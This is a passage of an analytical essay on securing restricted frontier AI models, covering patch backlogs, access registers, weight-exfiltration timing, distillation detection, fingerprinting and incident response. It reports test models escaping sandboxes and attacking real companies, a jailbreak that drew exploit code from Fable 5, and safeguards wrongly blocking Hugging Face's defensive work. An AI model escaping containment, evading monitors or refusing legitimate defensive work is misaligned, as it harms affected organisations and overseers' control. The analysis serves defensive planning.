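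Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, which has commercial side effects. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and a competitor left off the launch list might reasonably ask why. A developer could explain its decision more easily if it had published its selection criteria.

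### Flaws found and flaws patched

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say who had rated the severity of the 10,000 flaws or how many the partners had fixed.

Mozilla's result is more informative because it counts repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla owns the code, so it could fix the flaws without persuading anyone else to act.

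Progress has been much slower for open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest count on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
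| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

That estimate is rough. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably misses some patches. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, and some of those will be mistaken. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) records that the company stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings. "Patched" means only that a fix exists, and users may not have installed it.

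In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep an unpatched flaw secret, and in May it was still within the 90 days that researchers conventionally give a software maker before publishing. It does publish a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full description. Once the description is published, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A match shows that Anthropic did not alter its account in the meantime, but not that the flaw was serious.

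In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) raised further doubts after checking the public ledger about five months into the project. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The dashboard gave a total of 421 patches, but Garrity could find only 202 in the ledger. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, though anyone can repeat his comparison. He still considers AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws.

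Human labour limits how quickly flaws can be fixed. Security firms must reproduce each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, must then design a fix. Low-quality reports written by AI were already swamping maintainers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes unpatched bugs.

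In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of Claude credits for groups that help open-source maintainers (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Credits pay for more use of the model, so they will relieve the shortage of people only if Claude can write fixes that maintainers accept without much checking.

Finding a flaw without fixing it gives defenders little protection against a leak, because an attacker with the same model could find it too. The unpublished findings also become worth stealing. A plan should therefore set targets for the number of patches released and, where possible, installed.

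Organisations that can repair their own code and send updates to their users should usually get early access before those that would mainly find flaws for others to fix. Many of the organisations that can fix their own code may not need the restricted model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool called Claude Security, its customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. A developer could start defenders on public models and reserve the restricted one for flaws that those models miss.

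### What will still be exposed

Some weaknesses will outlast any head start measured in months. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker host a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it, but a device that contains the library stays exposed until its manufacturer builds the fix into an update and the owner installs it. Some equipment cannot take updates at all, so the fix may reach a hospital's older machines late or never.

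For such equipment, the head start is better used to limit what an attacker could reach. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, advised isolating and monitoring systems that operators cannot fix at once. The NSA was writing about encryption on sensitive government networks, but the same measures suit an old water pump controller. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs, which help whether or not a patch arrives in time.

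Encryption takes the longest to replace. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies said these discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA called them a "significant threat" in a separate statement (Daily Sabah). These descriptions can both be right, because a weakness that nobody can exploit yet is still serious if replacing the encryption takes years.

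The agencies urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist both future quantum computers and ordinary ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed this the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). An executive order from June sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for different parts of the most important systems, and gives US agencies until 2035 to finish. A head start would probably end years before even the earliest deadline.

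Replacement also can't protect what spies have already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so they can read it once they are able to break the encryption.

The replacement encryption may also have weaknesses. Days before the warning, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum standards use. The company said the attack had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. It is unclear whether the agencies had this research in mind, and the NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged. The advice to move now still seems sensible, because waiting for certainty would leave older encryption in place for longer. But buyers would be wise to choose equipment whose encryption can be changed again by a software update. The NSA cautions that buyers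 who ignore the issue could face costly hardware replacement later.

A discovery of this kind can leak too. CBS News raised the possibility that thieves could take code-breaking methods from AI companies, whose security has already failed several times. A written method is far easier to steal than a huge file of weights, and whoever has it no longer needs the model that found it. Anthropic showed its result to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. A containment plan should cover dangerous discoveries and list who may see them before defenders are ready.

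### Preparing for biological misuse

Early access helps less with defence against biological weapons, because there is no patch to release and most of the useful preparation doesn't require the restricted model.

One example is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who is buying and whether the order contains sequences from dangerous pathogens. This could stop someone from getting the material they need to follow harmful instructions, regardless of which model wrote them. But buyers could still go to a supplier that doesn't screen, so governments would need to get nearly all suppliers to take part.

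Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely, and investing in vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert and offers these ideas as a sketch. Governments could buy masks or tighten screening within months, but a new type of vaccine would take much longer.

Preparation therefore has to begin well before a restricted model appears, based on a forecast. In 2025, Toner thought the forecast for known pathogens was already clear enough to act on. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. If she was right, the buffer for that danger began more than a year before Mythos.

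Each added user of a model with dangerous biological skills brings the same risk of a leak as in cybersecurity, but can use the model for much less repair work. A developer should probably limit such a model to people testing its dangers and a few researchers with a specific need.

### Should more defenders have access?

Any early-access list leaves out far more defenders than it includes. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged real risks but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers "so they can detect, simulate, and respond to emerging threats", according to CBS News. A ban on open models goes much further than one company restricting its own, but the argument applies to both, since a small hospital outside Glasswing may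 face an attacker with a better model than the hospital has.

Hugging Face's experience that month supports the signatories' position. When the company investigated the attack by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on advanced Claude models wrongly classified its work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He did not address the defenders left off the list in that reply. Anthropic had addressed them more directly in May, when it argued that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos, and that without such safeguards almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply. On that view, a general release would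 give a small hospital a better tool but would also expose it to many more capable attackers at the same time.

The signatories also argued that open models allow people to discover and fix vulnerabilities. But the Glasswing figures show that people have found far more vulnerabilities in open-source software than they have fixed, so more people searching would mostly add to the backlog. Companies that repair their own code could make better use of wider access. However, Claude Security's customers got their 2,100 patches from a hosted model, so AI developers can help many of these companies without publishing weights.

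Another drawback of hosted models is that the provider can withdraw them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses and governments in allied countries losing access without warning or any contractual remedy. Some American Glasswing partners kept access to the preview version, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, while other security teams fell back on the weaker Opus 4.8.

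Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a defender has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries keep such models as a hedge and negotiate guarantees of access to the best closed ones. A developer could offer part of that guarantee by promising notice before it withdraws a restricted model, except when the law or a suspected leak requires it to act at once.

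## Monitoring access and noticing a leak

A developer has to notice a leak before it can close a stolen account or interrupt a theft. In April, Anthropic learned from an outsider that contractors were using Mythos Preview. Each kind of leak leaves traces in a different place. Usage records may show an intruder with a login, and network traffic may show someone copying out the weights. Distillation is often visible only when thousands of accounts are examined together. An escaping model can be detected by its connections to systems unrelated to its test.

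### A register of access

To catch an access leak, a developer needs a single register of every person, account, key and outside environment through which anyone could use the restricted model. Each entry should record how the developer checked the person's identity, which models and safeguard settings the entry allows, who approved it and when it expires. Without the register, no system can distinguish a contractor who opens Mythos but was only meant to use a different model from an authorized Mythos user.

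A list of approved customers is much shorter than this register. The table gives some of the people it would leave out.

| Who has access | Why a customer list leaves them out | What the register should record |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who rate a model's answers | They work for a vendor, which does its own hiring | Name, vendor, assigned models and the end date of the job |
| Outside testing companies | They use the model for a short project, often with safeguards off | Each test environment, its network settings and who checked them |
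| A cloud provider's staff | They can reach the machines without a customer account | The job roles that have physical or administrative access |
| Suppliers to an approved customer | The customer gave them a key | Every key that a customer has shared, and with whom |
| Government users on separate networks | The government runs the network | Which office watches for misuse and whom it tells |

AI keys have already leaked through customers' suppliers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, probably affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, who stole their victims' AI keys from the victims' software vendors. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic has required in its Cyber Verification Program since October, they could have used it for a week at most, and about three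 and a half days on average, unless they could also get the next key.

Claude Gov is a real example for the government row. It refuses less on national security work and runs on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds, where users need security clearances and must work from accredited networks. In February Anthropic disclosed that it did not monitor the model's use. A government may have good reasons to keep a company out of classified conversations, but then the government has to notice any leak there, and someone should have agreed in writing to do so.

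Identity checks are harder for contractors than for a developer's own staff. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, recommends that companies and governments cooperate on vetting designed for access to sensitive AI capabilities. Until such vetting exists, a developer that leaves vetting to its vendors could at least record which vendor checked each person and what the check involved.

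Expiry dates and account closures are only useful if access stops. A developer can test this by closing a dummy account, trying it through every route, including each cloud partner's platform, and timing how long each one keeps working. It also has to watch for the same people coming back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days. For a restricted model, a ban should therefore cover the account, the organisation and the people behind it.

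### Logs and alerts

When people use a model through a vendor or a cloud partner, some of the usage records belong to the organisation that the developer is trying to check. A partner with something to hide, or an intruder in its systems, could edit them. To prevent this, the developer can have each record sent immediately to storage that it controls and that accepts new entries but no changes. It can also have the records chained together, with each entry including a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the match with every later one. The developer keeps its own copy of the latest hash, since otherwise someone could rebuild the whole chain without being noticed.

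Neither method reveals events that nobody recorded. During the eleven months when Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked biological classifiers, comparing the number of answers the servers produced with the number the classifier system recorded might have exposed the gap much earlier. The servers produced roughly 400,000 answers a day on those platforms, and the classifier system recorded none of them. A developer can run this comparison daily for every route in the register without reading any conversations.

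Alerts for unusual behaviour involve a trade-off between missed intruders and false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people use a restricted model and a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand of them each day. It raises five false alarms a day. If it has a 10% chance each day of flagging a real intruder, it will miss a two-week intrusion about 23% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 14 times). A more sensitive setting might raise the daily chance to 30% and cut the chance of missing the intrusion to under 1%. But if that setting also flags one innocent user in a hundred each day, staff will have 50 false alarms a day to clear and may stop reading them carefully.

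An intruder who builds simple websites, as the Discord group reportedly did, would probably look even less unusual than the intruders this detector is designed to catch. Alerts based on the register work better here. If an account uses Mythos but its register entry does not include the model, something is wrong regardless of what the user typed. The system could block the request as well as report it.

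### Copies of the weights and the time to steal one

A developer should also keep a record of every copy of the weights, including backups, compressed versions, further-trained versions and copies on a partner's machines. Moving or opening a copy should require a second person's approval. This makes it harder for someone with one hijacked account to steal a model, but the second person has to confirm the request through another channel rather than just clicking "approve".

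Large files take time to move, so a developer can interrupt a theft. The transfer time is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each is 8 trillion bits, or about 1 terabyte. Copying it out takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second. If the developer limits outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, it takes 9.3 days.

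| Model file | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 2.8 trillion weights at 8 bits (the size of Kimi K3) | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 2.6 days | 26 days |

A team has to detect a theft and respond before the transfer finishes. At 1 gigabit a second, a team that reads its alerts each morning will usually discover the theft too late. Under the 10-megabit limit, the transfer takes more than a week without compression. Storing each weight in 4 bits, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat, shortens the transfer to 4.6 days, barely longer than a four-day holiday weekend.

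Splitting the file across several connections also weakens the limit if the limit applies to each connection separately. Ten connections at 10 megabits a second each would finish the 1-terabyte file in about 22 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic leaving the environment, and the count of unexplained data should run over weeks. If an alarm sounds when that count reaches 5% of the smallest usable copy, the threshold for the 4-bit file is 25 gigabytes, which takes 5.6 hours to send at 10 megabits a second. Staff then have about 4.4 days to stop the transfer before it finishes.

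A limit this tight is practical on some systems because text takes up little data. Ten megabits a second is about 1.25 million characters a second, enough for a group of machines to answer many users. But developers also have to move weights between their own data centres, which takes far more capacity. These transfers are the main reason for keeping the record of copies, because any large transfer that doesn't match an approved entry should trigger an alarm.

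Anthropic claimed only that its limits on outgoing data make stealing a multi-terabyte file slower and easier to detect. It also stops staff from writing weights to storage outside its protected systems, requires hourly renewal of the most powerful logins, and rejects stolen credentials used from an unapproved network location. Together these controls are more convincing than the data limits alone, but outsiders have no measurement of how quickly Anthropic would notice a transfer.

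A speed limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building. Hardware could help by keeping the weights encrypted even while the model runs, which is called confidential computing. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all their priorities and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. The module still has to be designed and built, so a framework written now can't depend on it.

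### Noticing an escape

Outgoing traffic can reveal an escaping model as well as a thief. A test environment needs at most a short list of permitted destinations, and an attempt to reach anything else should stop the run automatically. Before the model starts, a small program inside the environment can try to reach the internet, and the test does not begin if the program connects when it shouldn't. This check takes seconds and would probably have revealed the open connection in the environments that Irregular built for Anthropic.

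Monitoring the model's written reasoning is also useful. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company it had broken into was real. A second AI model checking that reasoning as it was written could have caught this, but Anthropic found it only in its July review.

Anthropic already had a monitor of this kind for its employees' use of Claude as a coding tool. In February it reported that an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of staff. The supervisor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Another model removed common false alarms, software summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

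The supervisor caught 91% of 187 staged cases of misbehaviour, and 98% and 100% of the cases in two smaller sets. Anthropic did not test the filter that discards most of the alerts, so the share of cases that reach a person could be well below 91%. A detection rate quoted in a plan should count only the cases where a person sees the alert.

### How developers recognise distillation

A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Many customers might write such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all exercising the same narrow skill.

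Developers therefore look for links between accounts. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata (information about a request other than its content) for all three companies it accused in February. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

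On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended similar checks in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they told developers to compare what an account pays with how much it uses, and to flag new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately rather than gradually.

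Anthropic's February figures were over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. Its September figures are much larger. The last column below shows traffic per account where Anthropic gives both numbers.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Accounts and traffic in one stretch | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 accounts; nearly 3 million a day at the peak | About 860 |
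| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 accounts; almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given | Unknown |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 accounts; 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 accounts; over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |

An alarm on heavy individual use might have caught Alibaba's accounts, which on average made a request every 100 seconds around the clock. It would have missed Moonshot's accounts, which made six requests a day, fewer than many office workers make. Only the links between those accounts would have exposed them. Linked accounts can also be spread across companies, so one provider may see only part of a campaign. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly connected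 to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on copying attempts in April 2026 through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

Restricting access to Mythos seems to make it harder to distill. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. It also watched Z.ai try to copy the hacking skills of the public Fable model, give up because of the safeguards, and turn to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. When a model has few verified users, a distillation campaign has little ordinary traffic to hide in. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were spread over 5,000 users, each user would account for more than 300 a day.

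However, Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. It also found that significant gains in coding and reasoning took fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A developer that monitors for distillation only on Mythos would therefore miss a route by which part of Mythos's capability can spread.

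### What the accused companies have said

The companies have mostly not answered in public, at least when reporters first asked. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not reply in June to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to hold China back. Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well.

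A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations in the September advisory groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation to learn from each other's models. Chen and Li (2026) added in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. Defending distillation doesn't address the main charge, which concerns fake accounts and stolen keys. Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation itself is legitimate.

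The complaint about evidence is stronger. Anthropic competes with these companies and holds the records behind its figures. The agencies' advisory is only partly independent support. According to SecureWorld, it relies on industry disclosures for its account of the largest networks of fake accounts and gives no direct evidence for the claim that the Chinese government probably knew.

The most disputed accusation is that Moonshot used Fable to build Kimi K3. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' objections that evidence was lacking and that K3 contained real technical innovations. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) said Moonshot had made no official comment by then. It also reported doubts that the 15 days between Fable's availability on 1 July and K3's preview on 16 July were enough for large-scale copying. Fable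 had also been online briefly in June, but that adds only a few days. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes traffic that went overwhelmingly to Anthropic's Opus models and does not mention Fable, so it supports the general charge against Moonshot better than the specific one about Fable.

### Recognising a copy

Once a suspicious model is in circulation, knowing its origin helps people judge how dangerous it is. Fingerprinting identifies a model by features that an unrelated model would be unlikely to share. If the suspect's weights are public, the developer can compare them directly with its own. Light further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so a stolen copy should still be recognisable. This comparison can't identify a distilled model, because its weights are different from the start.

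A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give odd answers to a set of secret questions. Suppose it plants 20, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each answer by accident. If someone trains a stolen copy further and only five answers survive, the chance of an unrelated model matching at least that many is still about one in 700,000. If only two survive, the chance is about one in 60. Two matches are therefore too weak as evidence for a public accusation, particularly if the developer has checked dozens of models.

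How many fingerprint answers survive further training depends on the model and the training, so the developer has to measure this itself. It can train copies of its model further, in several ways and for different lengths of time, and count how many answers survive. A framework that mentions fingerprinting should give those counts and the rate of accidental matches in unrelated models.

Watermarking marks the model's outputs instead. The developer uses a secret key to make the model slightly favour some words over others. Readers won't notice the preference, but a statistical test can detect it in a long text. A model trained on many marked answers may pick up the same preference, which could reveal distillation. However, training on other text weakens the signal, so the developer again needs to test how much remains.

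Cruder evidence can be ambiguous, as the case of Kimi K3 shows. The Insider reported that a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude had circulated, and that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 did so in a notable share of its answers. Distillation would explain this, but K3 might also have learned it from Claude's answers on public websites.

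A third possibility is that a tester using Moonshot's online service may have been talking to Claude itself. Anthropic says that Moonshot was secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and showing them the replies as Kimi's. Repeating the test on K3's downloadable weights, which Moonshot planned to release on 27 July, would rule out this possibility.

All of these methods require access to the suspect model or its outputs. They can help confirm where a public model came from, but the developer cannot use them on a stolen copy that the thief keeps private.

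### Privacy and other costs

Some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep their prompts and answers after processing them, an arrangement called zero data retention. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But the operator of the covert platform for virologists also used such a service, which hid the content of the requests. Anthropic concluded that offering its strongest biological capabilities safely requires retaining at least some data and checking users and their institutions.

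For a restricted model, it seems better to keep records than to delete everything, provided customers know before they sign that records will be kept. Past failures suggest how long to keep them. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest test incident and eleven months to close the gap in its biological classifiers. If it had deleted all its records after 30 days, it could not have investigated either properly. A developer could keep metadata for a year or more and conversations for a shorter time, and require two people to unlock the conversations.

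Privacy requirements can also leave gaps in a developer's internal monitoring. In February, a small minority of Anthropic's staff had opted out of the AI supervisor, some of them because they worked with customer data that needed privacy protections the supervisor could not yet provide. Their accounts may be among those an intruder would most like to use.

Customers may have commercial objections too. Google and Microsoft are Glasswing partners that develop their own AI models, and full logging lets Anthropic see what they ask Mythos about their unreleased software. Automating the checks and having a person read a conversation only after an alert would reduce this problem. The contract could also require the developer to tell the customer whenever someone reads one of its conversations.

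False alarms are a particular problem under the agencies' advice, which is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, because a warning would help them adapt. SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or someone running benchmarks can look much like a distiller, and that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. With Mythos, a false alarm could be dangerous, because a hospital's security team might receive a weakened analysis and believe that its network had no serious flaws. A developer that has already verified its users can ask them about odd behaviour or suspend them openly.

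Finally, the logs themselves are worth stealing. Some of the conversations that Anthropic traced to DeepSeek's relays contained live credentials for a Russian government database, so anyone who had stolen Anthropic's logs might have got those credentials. Logs from Mythos would also include descriptions of unpatched flaws. Logs therefore need almost as much protection as the weights, but they are harder to protect because they are much smaller. At 10 megabits a second, an attacker could copy a gigabyte of logs in less than 14 minutes.

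## Responding when a leak is suspected or confirmed

Once an alert suggests a leak, someone has to decide within minutes whether to cut off one user, a whole vendor or the model. A contingency plan specifies in advance who makes that decision and what happens next.

Such plans are still at an early stage. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues listed incident response frameworks and playbooks as work that still needs doing, and ranked them third for cost-effectiveness among all their priorities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency guide for generative AI services that a Chinese national standards committee issued in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The paper itself concentrates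 on prevention and monitoring, but restricted models also need plans for responding to a leak.

### The parts of a plan

A trigger is a signal that obliges someone to act. It might be an account using a model outside its register entry, unexplained outgoing data above a set limit, a test model contacting an unapproved address, or a tip from a reporter. Writing triggers down matters because people can easily explain away a warning when it appears. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

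How reliable a signal needs to be depends on the response it triggers. Over a two-week intrusion, the less sensitive detector in the earlier example would raise about 70 false alarms and one or two real ones, so about one alarm in fifty would be real. Those odds justify suspending an account for an hour while someone phones the user, but not switching the model off for everybody.

Severity grades tie each kind of incident to a decision-maker and a response. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could get it. A scale for leaks can use the same four criteria, but it must also score whether the developer can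 take back what has leaked. Otherwise a stolen login and a stolen model file could get much the same score.

The grades might look like this:

| Grade | Example | Who decides on wider steps | What happens at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspected | A contractor's account opens a model that its register entry does not include | The person on call | Suspend the account and preserve its records |
| 2. Confirmed, and the developer can end it | Outsiders have used the login for harmless tasks | The head of incident response | Close the route and look for related accounts |
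| 3. Confirmed, with lasting harm | The outsiders left with a working attack, or a test model broke into another company | A named senior executive | Warn the victims and the makers of affected software |
| 4. Confirmed, and nobody can recall it | Someone holds a copy of the weights, or has published a distilled model with the restricted skills | The chief executive | Alert the government and start warning defenders |

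The person on call should be able to cut access at any grade, even for a large customer, without asking permission. More senior people decide on steps that are harder to undo, such as a public warning. Someone has to be on call at all times. The intruders at Hugging Face moved through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

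Stopping a leak can conflict with preserving evidence when a machine holds weights, because restarting or wiping it can destroy traces of the intruder in its memory. Responders should block the machine's outgoing traffic, leave it running, and copy its memory and disks before anyone rebuilds it. Closing a misused account creates little conflict, because the usage records stay on the developer's servers. Responders should also suspend automatic deletion of records in the first hour, because retention periods can be short. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' retention of customer data from Fable 5.

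A list of contacts at other companies is necessary but may not be enough. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack, apparently to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then, four days after first making contact, that both companies were investigating the same incident. A plan should therefore list the details the two sides will compare in their first conversation, such as stolen credentials, internet addresses and times.

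Outside investigators also belong on the contact list. OpenAI (2026) brought in CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and asked METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. Agreeing on confidentiality and access terms takes time, so a developer should ideally sign contracts with investigators before it needs them.

The plan also needs conditions for restoring service. Staff should have found and closed the route of the leak, and someone who did not make the repair should have tried that route again and failed. The reviewers of the logs should have written down their conclusions, including what they could not establish. A named person should then sign off on restoring service.

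### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had to shut down its most powerful models in June without any agreed conditions for restoring them. On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

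Outlook Business reported that Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The reported trigger was a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally took the findings to three senior officials, including the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and hosts its models.

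Anthropic argued that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos, because every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others who have the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result holds up, the jailbreak would score very low for capability on Anthropic's proposed scale. That scale did not exist on 12 June, but by 18 June Anthropic was drafting one with the White House, according to a Politico report relayed by IBTimes UK.

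The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Accounts differ on what the Glasswing partners lost. IBTimes UK reported that some 200 firms lost the model, but also that some American partners kept it. The confusion seems to arise because there are two restricted models. The order covered Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models would stay available, which should include the older Mythos Preview. Outlook Business reported that Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, had confirmed to Bloomberg that they still had Mythos Preview during the cut-off. It is unclear how many other partners kept it. ENISA, the EU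 agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned that Friday that it would no longer get access. Anthropic may therefore have treated foreign partners more strictly than the order's wording required.

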